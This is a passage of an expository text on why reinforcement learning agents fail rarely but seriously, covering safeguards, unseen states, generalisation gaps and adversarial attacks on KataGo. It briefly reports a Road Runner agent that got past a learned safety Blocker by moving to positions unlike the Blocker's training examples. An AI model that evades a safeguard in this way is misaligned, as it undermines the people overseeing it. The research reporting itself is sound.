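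Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, tried to get the same benefit with less computation. They used PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, and had a second network predict the whole distribution of returns from each state. Training then penalised states whose predicted distribution had extreme tails. The table compares this method with PPO alone and with the method of Rahn and colleagues. It gives the standard deviation of returns after one more update, averaged over ten training runs, so lower is better.

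| Task | PPO | Rejecting updates | Penalising extreme tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 196 |

Penalising extreme tails reduced the standard deviation by about 75 percent in Hopper and Walker2D but increased it by 56 percent in HalfCheetah. Jabs and colleagues think this is because PPO's own predictions already tracked the variation in HalfCheetah well, so the penalty did more harm than good. This is a plausible guess, but it is based on only four tasks. A smaller standard deviation doesn't guarantee fewer rare failures.

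Making each update smaller can also help. *Zero Collapse* (2026) studies tasks where the reward jumps at a threshold. Policies trained on these tasks with a fixed learning rate can collapse and earn almost nothing, but adjusting the size of the updates allowed learning to continue where the fixed rate had failed. However, if the network ranks the wrong action highest, smaller updates only slow the damage.

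The choice of training algorithm may also matter. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) compares PPO with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the parameters and move towards those that score well. The experimenters trained agents on a series of tasks, then made random changes to the parameters of policies that had solved a task and measured how large the changes could be before half of 64 altered copies lost it. Policies from evolution strategies tolerated changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as those from PPO, depending on how the experimenters defined losing the task. The comparison excluded the 27 percent of PPO's policies that had not solved their task. A real training update may also do more damage than a random change of the same size.

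Many methods for stabilising training address training runs that end badly rather than rare failures in the trained policy. *Stabilizing Policy Gradient Methods via Reward Profiling* (2025) describes an addition to PPO and two other algorithms that turned some disastrous training results into usable policies. This wastes fewer training runs, but the usable policies could still fail once in 10,000 episodes.

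### Random actions

A policy that samples its actions can fail even if it gives the best action the highest probability. If the policy has probability q of choosing a fatal action at each of T steps, it fails with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵀ. With q at 1 in 100,000 and 1,000 steps, that is about 1 percent. The Pong agent that was still learning attempted catastrophes at about these rates per frame and per episode.

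Training often encourages this randomness on purpose. Saunders and colleagues gave their agent a small bonus for keeping its choices varied, a common way to keep an agent exploring. The usual formula for turning a network's outputs into probabilities also gives every action a nonzero probability.

Freezing the network and comparing sampled actions with the most probable ones isolates the effect of this randomness. In Pong, the frozen agent averaged 0.003 attempted catastrophes per episode when it sampled its actions and none when it took the most probable ones, so sampling appears to have caused the failures that remained after learning stopped. The result without sampling has a standard error of 0, but a test with no failures doesn't show that the true rate is zero.

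Removing the randomness while the agent was still learning instead raised the rate from 0.012 to 0.079. This may be because an agent that always takes its top-rated action will repeat a mistake until an update corrects it, while an agent that samples its actions may do something else at the next step. Random actions also can't explain the missteps that Rahn and colleagues found, since the policies they studied were deterministic.

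Once an agent's weights are frozen, the remedy is to have it always take the most probable action, provided this doesn't leave it stuck. A developer can easily test the same network with and without this setting before choosing.

### Safeguards outside the policy

A developer can also accept an imperfect learned policy and block its dangerous actions. In a driving system designed by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a learned policy chooses a manoeuvre, such as overtaking or giving way. A planner that doesn't learn chooses the path, following fixed rules that keep the car on the road and away from other vehicles. These rules still hold if the learned policy forgets or acts at random. But the planner relies on predictions of where other vehicles will go, so a wrong prediction can still lead to a crash.

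*Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019) restricts the agent to acceptable actions while it learns, and the restricted agents had no collisions in the tests. Agents that chose at random among the same actions were also safe but very inefficient, so the safety came from the restriction, while learning made the agents efficient.

Such rules are hard to write when the input is an image. Saunders and colleagues had a person watch the agent for about four and a half hours and block every dangerous action. They then trained a network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. In Pong, it stopped every catastrophe, even with an agent they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

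The Blocker was less successful in Road Runner, where a bird has to escape from a coyote and the catastrophe was dying on the first level. Agents in this game can score more by dying at the right moment, because they then repeat part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare for 16 million frames. The agent then learned to wait for the coyote in the top right corner of the screen, a position that looked unlike the Blocker's training examples. After Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labeling mistakes and retrained the Blocker, the death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Without any Blocker, it was 0.005.

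## States the agent never met

A policy can fail in situations unlike its training examples, as the Blocker did in Road Runner. The policy's own actions determine which states it sees during training, so a skilled agent gets little practice in states far from its usual path.

On the cart task, an unskilled agent lets the pole lean in every direction, so it experiences many angles and speeds. A skilled agent keeps the pole nearly upright and therefore gets almost no new experience of other positions.

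### Visiting frequency

The visiting frequency of a state is the share of its time that a policy spends there:

d(s) = (steps spent in state s) / (all steps), over a very large number of episodes

Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, call the full set of these shares the on-policy distribution. This distribution depends on the policy as well as the environment, so it shifts as the agent learns. The cart's four numbers vary continuously, so in practice a tester would count visits to a small range, such as all leans between 8 and 9 degrees.

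A state can be missing from recent training data for three reasons, each with a different remedy: the agent rarely reaches it, the agent never reaches it under its policy, or no policy could reach it.

| State | Example from the cart task | How the agent could practise it |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely visited | Pole leaning 3 degrees with the cart near the edge | Train for longer |
| Reachable but never visited | Pole 11 degrees over and falling fast, after several wrong pushes | Take other actions, or start there |
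| Unreachable in training | Pole 30 degrees over, since episodes end at 12 degrees | Change the simulator's rules or starts |

Weltevrede and colleagues count a state as reachable if an agent following at least one possible policy would have a nonzero chance of encountering it during training. Reachability therefore depends on the starting states used in training and the environment's dynamics, not on what the agent has learned.

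A state the agent cannot reach on its own can still be a fair test. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a grid where the agent starts at a fixed square and moves right at every step. It can never reach the top left corner, but it could still get to the goal if placed there.

Some states that an agent can't reach in training are new only in how they combine familiar elements. A car may have met cyclists, pedestrians and lorries in training, but never a cyclist beside a lorry at a roundabout. If each of five positions around the car can hold any of ten kinds of road user, there are 100,000 combinations. Duan, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* that more exploration doesn't help if the training environment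 never produces the combination. A designer could add some of the missing combinations, but not all of them.

### How many failures come from unseen starts

Suppose 2 percent of an agent's starts are of a kind that never occurred in training, and the agent fails from 40 percent of them. From all other starts it fails 0.1 percent of the time. Its failure rate is

0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.00898

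or about 0.9 percent. The unseen kind contributes 0.008 of this, so it accounts for 89 percent of the failures.

A test of 100 ordinary episodes has a 41 percent chance of showing no failures. The test usually includes unseen starts, two on average, but the agent has a 36 percent chance of succeeding from both of two such starts. A tester who knew about these starts could run 20 episodes from them alone and expect eight failures.

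Practice on the unseen starts might prevent fewer than 89 percent of the failures, because those starts may also be harder. If an agent trained on them still failed from 10 percent of them, practice would lower the failure rate by 0.02 × (0.40 − 0.10), or 0.6 percentage points, which is two thirds of the total. To separate the effects of unfamiliarity and difficulty, a researcher has to train a comparison agent on those starts.

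### How one error leads to others

An episode can also start in a familiar state and move into an unfamiliar one. If the cart agent pushes the wrong way a few times, the pole may lean 6 degrees, an angle at which a skilled agent has had little recent practice. Its next push is then more likely to be wrong too, and a wrong push makes the pole lean further.

*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in robots that learn by copying demonstrations. A good demonstrator rarely makes mistakes, so the data contain few examples of recovering from them. The paper cites an older result that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length.

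A simple model shows where the square comes from. Suppose a policy makes an error with probability ε at each familiar step, and after its first error it never gets back on track. An early error spoils nearly the whole episode and a late one spoils only the end, so over T steps the expected number of spoiled steps is about

εT² / 2

With ε at 1 in 10,000, this is about 2 steps in an episode of 200 and about 8 in an episode of 400. If the policy always recovered immediately, the figures would be εT, or 0.02 and 0.04 steps.

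Reinforcement learning gives an agent some protection because the agent trains on the consequences of its own mistakes and can learn to recover from them. This protection weakens as the mistakes become rarer, and the network may forget how to recover from them.

*Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (Grislain, Kappel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline from one task to the next. On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark, a robot arm carries out five instructions in a row, so each task after the first begins in a scene the arm has already changed. A policy trained only on demonstrations completed the first task in 83.9 percent of 1,000 sequences and all five in 29.2 percent. If it had completed every task as reliably as the first, it would have completed all five in 0.839⁵, or 42 percent. After each success, it completed the next task only 74 to 79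 percent of the time. Unfamiliar scenes may not explain the whole difference, because later tasks may also be harder in themselves.

### A bound that charges for poor coverage

Some agents plan by using a learned model of the environment to predict what would follow from each course of action. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, proved a bound on how wrong such a prediction can be. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the return that the model predicts for a policy differs from the policy's actual expected return by at most

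δ(c) + √(0.35 × c × η)

The first term, δ(c), is the probability that an episode enters a poorly covered situation, one that the policy reaches more than c times as often as the training data did. The second term accounts for prediction errors in well-covered situations. The η in that term is the model's excess prediction error on its training distribution, in bits per episode.

Suppose η is 0.0001 and c is 10, and the policy has a 2 percent chance of entering a poorly covered situation. The bound is then 0.02 + 0.019, or about 0.04. If the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the true success rate is within 4 percentage points of the predicted one.

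The proof compares the real environment with a hypothetical one that follows the real rules until the episode enters a poorly covered situation, then follows the learned model's rules. Episodes in the two environments can differ only if they reach such a situation, which happens with probability δ(c). Poor coverage therefore adds to the bound only once per episode, however many further errors follow.

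Suwandi also showed that neither term can be dropped. In one of his examples, the training data contain only a safe action, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. The model has no error on these data, but it predicts that an untried action gives the same reward with probability 0.1, when the true probability is 0.9. The agent therefore always chooses the safe action and loses an average reward of 0.4 per episode.

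The opposite error can be more dangerous, because a planner searches for the action with the best prediction and so tends to choose untried actions that the model overrates. Planning can therefore raise δ(c) itself. The bound is also hard to apply, because δ(c) depends on the real environment and a tester can't always estimate it from the data. The bound doesn't cover a policy network that chooses actions without a model.

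### Starting trained agents off their usual path

Witty and colleagues tested how a trained agent performs off its usual path in Amidar, an Atari game. The player moves along a grid of lines, scores the first time it crosses each segment, and must avoid five enemies. The researchers wrote their own version of the game so they could change one detail at a time, and trained an improved form of DQN from the game's single fixed start.

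To reach states that the agent could have met but normally didn't, researchers let it take over from a human player or another agent, or made it take 10 or 20 random actions in the middle of a game. To create states the agent could never reach, they changed the board before play began by removing or shifting enemies, adding a segment, marking up to four segments as already crossed, or moving the player to a random position.

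Marking a single segment as crossed cut the agent's reward roughly tenfold, although this change left the board slightly closer to completion. With marked segments or a new starting position, the agent often stood still until an enemy caught it.

The changes themselves did not make the game much harder. Witty and colleagues trained comparison agents under each change. Those trained with marked segments earned 77 percent of the ordinary agent's reward in the normal game, and those trained with random starting positions earned 90 percent. An agent trained with fewer enemies earned only 14 percent, but its training had probably gone wrong, since fewer enemies should make the game easier.

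The agent's predictions of future reward were about right on average in the normal game, but they were always too high off its usual path, so they gave no warning. Duan and colleagues found something similar in a simulated roundabout, where a learned value function gave new combinations of vehicles much the same ratings as familiar ones. In the conditions where Witty and colleagues' agent did worst, the activations inside its network were furthest from those that training states had produced. A monitor that measured this distance might therefore detect problems that the value estimates miss.

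Training for longer raised the agent's reward in the normal game but slightly reduced it elsewhere, as expected if its practice becomes concentrated on one path. Starting each training episode with 50 random actions nearly doubled its reward from human positions and in all the unreachable conditions.

Amidar was easy to memorise because its start never varied and its enemies moved on a set schedule. The agent may have learned parts of a fixed route, much as the Brute did in other Atari games. An agent trained with sticky actions might have lost less.

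### Why practice in reachable states helps in unreachable ones

Random opening moves help in states that those moves can reach, as expected. They also help in unreachable states, and Weltevrede and colleagues offer an explanation using a small example.

An agent starts at one of the four ends of a cross and has to move to the centre. Each starting position has its own background colour. If the agent always takes the shortest route, it sees each colour with only one correct move, so it can succeed by memorising which move goes with which colour. PPO learned all four cases perfectly this way, then failed on a white background. If the agent also practises from the other ends of the cross with each colour, colour no longer predicts the correct move. The agent then has to use its position, which works on a white background too.

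Extra training data can also introduce errors. Weltevrede and colleagues trained DQN on 200 layouts of a grid with four rooms and tested it on 200 others with a different goal position or different doorways. Adding random moves to the training data slightly improved the test results but made the value estimates less accurate. DQN estimates the value of a move partly from its estimate of the best next move. A randomly exploring agent often never tries that next move, so the network learns from an untested estimate.

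Their method, Explore-Go, avoids this by exploring only at the beginning of each training episode. After a random number of steps, the agent starts trying to reach the goal, and the program trains the policy only on the steps that follow. The agent therefore practises from unusual positions and experiences the results of its own choices.

Explore-Go did better on new layouts than both plain DQN and a method that explores throughout training. The continuously exploring agent covered more of the possible states and actions, but its value estimates were worse. Coverage alone is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will handle unfamiliar states. Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't fully isolate the effect of accurate value estimates, and most of their tasks involve reaching a location.

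### Robots and displaced objects

Moving a cup can be enough to put a robot in an unfamiliar state. Liu and colleagues studied this problem in simulation with OpenVLA, a network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The robot had to pick up an object and put it in a container. The researchers trained OpenVLA further, either on demonstrations or with PPO, then tested both versions with new object positions, new starting poses for the arm, and objects that moved during the episode.

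PPO's advantage was largest in these tests and moderate with new objects and instructions. It had no clear advantage with new backgrounds and textures. This pattern fits the account of compounding errors, since a robot that practises meets its own near misses and can learn to correct them. New backgrounds and textures don't require such corrections. But the two methods also differ in how much varied experience they provide, so the comparison doesn't show that learning to recover fully explains PPO's advantage.

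Developers can also expose an agent to more states by choosing where its practice attempts start. Grislain and colleagues started some of their robot's attempts from the scenes where earlier successful attempts had ended, and gave it new instructions. Those scenes contain object arrangements that an ordinary reset never produces. They then trained the robot on its own successful attempts using supervised learning. After three rounds, its success rate on single CALVIN tasks in settings outside the original demonstrations had risen from 89.8 to 95.2 percent, and its rate of completing all five tasks in a row had risen from 29.2 to 71.3 percent.

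The improved robot still succeeded less often later in the sequence. It completed the first task 97.5 percent of the time, but after four successes it completed the fifth only 90 percent of the time. The gains cannot be attributed to coverage alone, because the training also taught the robot's planner and controller to work together better.

Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, gave a pretrained robot policy as little as one demonstration of a new task and then let it practise by reinforcement learning. A single demonstration shows only one path, and on some tasks the robot at first succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. Practice made it more reliable when objects were near their original positions, and gradually widening the range of positions made it more reliable farther away, without more demonstrations. Positions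 that required handling the object differently remained difficult. Widening the range helps only if the robot succeeds at the new positions often enough to learn.

### Opponents that search for unseen states

Unlike a gust of wind or a misplaced cup, an opponent can seek out an agent's weaknesses. In April 2019, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five, a team of agents that had learned the battle game Dota 2 largely by playing against copies of itself. OpenAI Five won nearly all of several thousand games but lost to some human teams.

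A win rate against the public is an average over opponents. If one team in 200 knew a trick that beat the agents 90 percent of the time, and the agents beat every other team, they would still win more than 99.5 percent of games. They would lose more often once other teams learned the trick.

A program can search for such tricks systematically. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacker trained to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. KataGo also learned mainly from games against itself, so it practised in positions its own style of play produces. The attacker lures KataGo into building a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. Such rings are probably rare in games between strong players.

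KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested a later version trained on positions from further attacks. The table shows the results at different amounts of search, measured in visits. At one visit, KataGo chooses its moves with almost no search.

| KataGo | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
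| Before defensive training | Original | 1 | 1,048 of 1,048 |
| Before defensive training | Original | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 |
| May 2023 version | Original | 1 | 118 of 2,000 |
| May 2023 version | Original | 600 | 0 of 400 |
| Later version | Retrained | 65,536 | 56 percent |

The defence worked against the original attacker. With 600 visits per move, KataGo won all 400 games, which puts that attacker's chance of winning below 0.75 percent at 95 percent confidence. But the bound applies only to that opponent. After further training, the attacker could beat the May 2023 version too, including in one game where KataGo used 100,000 visits per move. The attacker still built a ring, but in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

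Against the later version of KataGo, the retrained attacker made a larger, oblong ring. Its 56 percent success rate was well below the original attacker's against the undefended program, so the defence had made attacks harder. But the extra training positions protected KataGo only against attacks like those it had practised, not against rings in general, and the next attacker found other attacks that worked.

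These win rates don't measure how often KataGo loses in ordinary play, since an ordinary opponent rarely produces such positions. Importance sampling can't convert the win rates into an ordinary loss rate, because nobody knows how often future opponents will use the attack, and publishing it may make it more common.

### Failures in familiar states

Agents also fail in states they know well. Even the best possible policy often fails on Frozen Lake, which has only sixteen squares that the agent may have crossed thousands of times. Random choice of actions seems to have caused the frozen Pong agent's remaining mistakes. Extra coverage would not fix either problem. In Suwandi's bound, the second term remains even if the agent never enters a poorly covered situation.

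Almost any failure can be attributed to an unseen state, because the cart's four numbers almost never repeat exactly and nearly every state in a test is therefore new in the strictest sense. This explanation can be tested only if the researcher chooses a measure of familiarity before looking at the failures, such as the number of training states within a given distance, and compares failure rates at different levels of familiarity.

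An agent may start an episode in a familiar state and still reach unfamiliar ones later. More than half of the falls by Xu and colleagues' humanoid began from starting states already logged as successes during training, but it may have passed through unfamiliar poses before it fell.

Many failures happen only when an agent makes a mistake in a familiar state and then responds poorly in an unfamiliar one. If an agent makes such a mistake in 1 percent of episodes and recovers in 90 percent of those, it fails in 0.1 percent of episodes. Halving the number of mistakes would halve the failure rate, and so would raising the recovery rate to 95 percent. Because these failures require both the mistake and the poor response, no single percentage of them can be attributed to unseen states.

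## The gap between training and test environments

A driving agent trained on 500 tracks may have learned every bend in them and still leave the road on a new one. Testers have to keep some environments out of training to find out how much an agent's performance depends on having trained in the environments where it is tested.

The environments have to form a family, which means that they share the same rules but differ in detail. Examples are the levels of a video game, the layouts of a kitchen, and the objects a robot has to lift. Let D be the probability distribution the levels come from, and let c₁ to c_N be the N levels used in training. If J(π, c) is the expected return of policy π on level c, the generalisation gap is

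gap(π) = (1/N) Σ J(π, cᵢ) − E[J(π, c)]

where the expectation is over new levels c drawn from D. If each episode scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, the gap is the success rate on the training levels minus the success rate on new ones. An agent that succeeds in 98 percent of episodes on its training levels and 85 percent on new levels has a gap of 13 percentage points.

The training and test levels have to come from the same distribution. If the test levels are also larger or darker, the difference in success rates combines the effect of new levels with the effect of harder ones.

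Chance also affects the measured gap when there are few training levels. Suppose an agent has memorised nothing and fails on a tenth of all levels. In a random set of 100 training levels, the share it fails on has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so a measured gap of 3 points in either direction could easily be due to chance. Drawing several training sets and training a new agent on each reduces this error.

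### Testing on the training levels

Supervised-learning researchers routinely test a program on examples they have kept out of training, but reinforcement-learning researchers mostly did not. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) observed that the field's most common benchmarks used the same environments for training and testing. They suggested that this was why few researchers used the standard remedies for overfitting (learning details of the training examples that don't carry over to new ones). Those remedies have no visible benefit if the test contains nothing new.

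Some benchmarks had begun to separate training and test environments. One used different levels of the game *Sonic the Hedgehog* for each. But *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) reports that agents struggled to generalise from the few training levels available, which made progress hard to measure.

Other researchers used programs to generate as many levels as they wanted. Chiyuan Zhang, Vinyals, Munos and Bengio (2018) did this with grid mazes. According to Cobbe and colleagues' summary of the results, agents had a large capacity to memorise particular mazes, and sticky actions and random starts often failed to prevent it. Unlike the Brute, a neural network takes the screen as input, so it can probably recognise a maze and produce the right move for each position even when an earlier move took effect late.

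*A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Amy Zhang, 2018) studied the problem in continuous control tasks and found that more training seeds improved generalisation. It also used randomised rewards to measure memorisation, because an agent can score well on rewards that follow no pattern only by remembering them.

### How many levels it takes to close the gap

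Cobbe and colleagues built CoinRun, a platform game that can generate about four billion levels. The character starts at the far left and has to reach a coin at the far right within 1,000 steps. Touching an obstacle kills the character immediately. The only reward is a fixed amount for reaching the coin, so the average return is proportional to the success rate.

Researchers trained nine agents for 256 million steps each. Eight agents had training sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and the ninth played a new level in every episode, for a total of about two million. Each final result is an average over 10,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated the whole experiment five times with new training sets.

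The agents overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels, and the gap was still noticeable with 16,000. The agent that never repeated a training level did best on new ones. On a harder version of the game, with several coins and moving monsters, agents overfitted with up to about 4,000 levels.

The team then tried to narrow the gap for agents trained on 500 levels. Penalising large parameters and covering parts of the image with coloured rectangles both helped, but combining such methods added only a little. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones during training helped more than any of these methods, as did a larger bonus for varied choices. Randomness often failed to prevent memorisation in the mazes, so its effect seems to depend on the game.

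Cobbe and colleagues extended this approach to 16 games the following year with their Procgen benchmark. They trained agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost every game, the agents strongly overfitted to small sets, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels.

In many of the games, adding levels beyond a certain number also improved performance on the training levels. In supervised learning, a larger training set usually makes the training score worse, because there is more to fit. Cobbe and colleagues think the agent learns skills on the easier levels in a large set that it needs for the harder ones.

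A small gap between training and test performance can mean that an agent performs poorly on both. In some Procgen games, the gap with 500 training levels was small only because the agents also played poorly on those levels. For example, an agent that succeeds on 20 percent of its training levels and 19 percent of new ones has a gap of one percentage point.

Another experiment by Cobbe and colleagues showed that an agent can look competent without having learned the game. The agent played the levels in a fixed order, advancing when it completed one and returning to the first when it failed, which roughly imitates training on Atari games. In most of the games, agents learned to complete the first several levels. Tests with the levels in random order showed that the agents had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general.

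### Reading a Procgen score

Cobbe and colleagues recommended 500 training levels for routine comparisons, or 200 for the easier version of each game, because studying large training sets takes a lot of computation. They chose 500, which is near the point where agents begin to generalise, to leave a gap between training and test scores that better algorithms could close. The scores do not show how well the same algorithm would do with 10,000 levels.

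The recommendation caught on. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes the design and results of a 2020 competition that used Procgen to compare algorithms on learning speed and generalisation. *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the 200-level protocol as common practice and averages its results over 100 test episodes. One hundred episodes may be enough to rank algorithms, but not to reveal rare failures.

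Procgen is also unsuitable for demonstrating very low failure rates. Its designers believe that more than 99 percent of the levels in each game are solvable, but they don't guarantee it. If an agent fails on 0.5 percent of levels, all of those levels could be unsolvable.

*Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares CoinRun agents trained on only 500 levels with an agent trained on unlimited levels, which it treats as the gold standard. Suppose a 500-level agent succeeds on 98 percent of its training levels and 85 percent of new ones, while the unlimited agent succeeds on 97 percent of new ones. More training levels could then remove 12 of the 15 percentage points of failure on new levels. Removing the other 3 points requires another remedy, such as a better network or longer training, unless those levels are impossible to complete.

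### An agent that repeats a wrong guess

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that agents do poorly on new levels both because their networks make errors there and because reinforcement learning produces policies that respond badly to those errors.

A guessing game illustrates this. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and has to name it. The episode ends when it answers correctly. Until then, it loses one point for each wrong answer and has to guess again for the same picture, up to 20 guesses.

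Ghosh and colleagues trained a DQN agent to label 10,000 pictures, then tested it on new ones, allowing repeated guesses until time ran out. The agent either labeled a picture correctly on the first guess or repeated the same wrong answer, because its policy depended only on the picture, which didn't change between guesses. Two modified agents performed equally well in training but did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other tried the labels in order of confidence.

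The difference is easy to calculate for three labels. Suppose a new picture has a 70 percent chance of being a coat, 20 percent a shirt and 10 percent a dress, given everything the agent has learned.

| Rule for guessing | Average number of wrong guesses | Chance of never being right |
|---|---|---|
| Always say "coat" | 6 | 30% |
| Coat, then shirt, then dress | 0.4 | 0 |
| Guess at random, favouring likelier labels | 1.6 | 0.15% |

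An agent that always says "coat" makes 20 wrong guesses in 30 percent of episodes, an average of 0.3 × 20 = 6 per episode. An agent that works through the labels makes one wrong guess for a shirt and two for a dress, an average of 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4. The random rule is for an agent that can't remember its earlier guesses. Ghosh and colleagues proved that, without a time limit, such an agent does best if it chooses each label with a probability proportional to the square root of that label's chance of being right. Here it would say "coat" 52 percent of the time, "shirt" 28 percent and "dress" 20 percent.

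The first two agents recognise clothes equally well, but one fails in 30 percent of episodes and the other never does.

### The argument from hidden information

The general argument has seven steps:

1. In training, the agent experiences only some of the levels it may face later.
2. Several different accounts of how the other levels work fit that experience, just as several labels fit the new picture.
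3. In a test episode, one of these accounts is true from beginning to end, but the agent can't observe which.
4. A task whose outcome depends on a fact the agent can't observe is a task with hidden information. A new level is therefore such a task, even if the screen shows its complete state.
5. In tasks with hidden information, the best policy generally makes use of what has already happened in the episode. If the agent has no memory, the best policy may have to choose at random.
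6. Standard reinforcement learning looks for the best policy on the training levels. Nothing is hidden there, so one fixed action for each state is enough.
7. Standard reinforcement learning can therefore produce a policy that is perfect on the training levels but much worse on new ones than another policy the agent could have learned from the same experience.

Ghosh and colleagues call the task in step 4 an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of a decision task with hidden information, and "epistemic" means that the information is hidden because of what the agent doesn't know. The expected return in a test is

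J(π) = Σ P(M | training data) × J_M(π)

where M ranges over the environments that fit the training data and J_M(π) is the policy's expected return if M is the real one.

A policy can choose the best action in nearly all of these environments and still have a poor average return. Suppose an action earns 1 point in 99 percent of the possible environments but loses 199 points in the rest. Its average return is 0.99 − 1.99 = −1, while doing nothing returns 0. Even choosing between the two by coin toss is better, with an average of −0.5. If the training set happens to include no environment where the action loses points, the agent earns a point every time it takes the action, and nothing in training discourages it.

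### How far the argument reaches

The agent's uncertainty shrinks as it trains on more levels. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can look through every window, which works 95 percent of the time, or read a map. In the training zoos it learns to read the maps perfectly, so training favours the map. In a new zoo, the map is the worse choice if the robot misreads more than 5 percent of new maps. With enough training zoos, it would misread fewer than that, and the map would be the better choice in new zoos too. The argument therefore matters more for an agent with 200 training levels than for one with 10,000.

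The formula for the expected return also requires knowing how probable each possible environment was before training. Nobody knows this for the levels of a video game, so in practice the formula describes an ideal and can't be used to calculate a score. In the guessing game, though, an agent that has just learned that an answer is wrong shouldn't repeat it, whatever the exact probabilities are.

Remembering mistakes helps an agent only if it survives them. In CoinRun, touching an obstacle ends the episode, so the agent can't try another jump and find the right one by process of elimination. Hidden information could still make a cautious approach the best one.

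A simple response to the argument is to make every policy a little random, and the CoinRun experiments suggest that this often works. Ghosh and colleagues show that it can also fail badly. In their example, an agent goes through a series of forks, and the goal is at the end of either the path that always turns left or the one that always turns right. Without memory, the agent should choose at random at the first fork and then keep turning the same way, which gets it to the goal half the time. Randomness helps only at the first fork, where the agent doesn't know which way to go. If there are 20 forks and the agent takes a wrong turn with a probability of 10 percent at every fork after the first, it reaches the goal only about 7 percent of the time.

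### Four policies that have to agree

Ghosh and colleagues designed an algorithm, LEEP, that makes the agent more random only where it is uncertain. It trains four policies:

1. The program draws four overlapping samples of the training levels, one for each policy.
2. Each policy trains on its own sample using PPO, with a penalty for differing from the combined policy.
3. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four gives it, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

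If all four policies give "left" a probability of 0.9, the combined policy does too. If three give left 0.9 and the fourth gives right 0.9, the highest probability for each action is 0.9, so the fourth policy alone is enough to make the combined policy choose each direction half the time. Averaging the four would give left a probability of 0.7.

The experiments compared LEEP with PPO on four Procgen games in which earlier research had found large gaps between training and test performance, using 200 training levels and five training runs. LEEP scored significantly higher than PPO on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. In BigFish it matched PPO's average and varied less between training runs. LEEP's gap was smaller than PPO's in all four games. With only 50 levels of Maze, PPO, unlike LEEP, became worse on new levels as training continued and ended up below the untrained policy it had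 started from.

Training four policies without the penalty gave better results than PPO in Maze but worse results than LEEP. Averaging the policies also gave worse results than LEEP, so its benefit doesn't come just from having several policies. But the experiments measured returns, not how often agents got stuck repeating a useless action, so they don't show that LEEP worked for the proposed reason. LEEP's combined policy also has no memory, so it can't use process of elimination. Ghosh and colleagues describe it as a crude approximation to the ideal.

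### New scenes and new objects for robots

Researchers now also test robots in environments withheld from training. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, started with a pretrained policy that could pick up household objects in simulation about 30 percent of the time. They trained it further on between 1 and 144 tasks, each combining an object with a scene. They then tested it on the same objects in new scenes and on six objects it had never been trained on.

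They compared three ways of learning from practice. In the first, the policy learns to copy its own successful attempts. The other two use a critic, a network that predicts how well each action will turn out. In the second, the critic chooses among 32 actions proposed by an unchanged policy. In the third, it helps train the policy to produce better actions.

Practising a single task made the robot worse with new objects. When it practised more tasks, both methods that used a critic began to improve on the original policy, by up to 58 percentage points in new scenes and up to 39 with new objects, while copying successes helped much less.

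Training with one object in 16 scenes hardly improved the robot's success with other objects, but training with more objects improved its success with both new objects and new scenes. New objects often require a different grip, while a new scene mostly just looks different. The gap between training and test performance can therefore be small for new scenes and large for new objects, a difference that is lost if the gap is reported as a single figure.

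The average also hid a serious failure. After 144 tasks, the critic-trained policy picked up atomisers 58 percent of the time but wine bottles only 12 percent of the time, far less often than the original policy did. When a critic chose the unchanged policy's actions, the success rate for wine bottles was about 44 percent. A buyer who looked only at the average for new objects would conclude that training the policy was better, without seeing that it had made the robot worse at picking up bottles.

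On LIBERO, whose tasks differ much more from one another, further training only caused forgetting on unseen tasks. Korniak and colleagues ran all these experiments in simulation.

### Planners that should solve every instance

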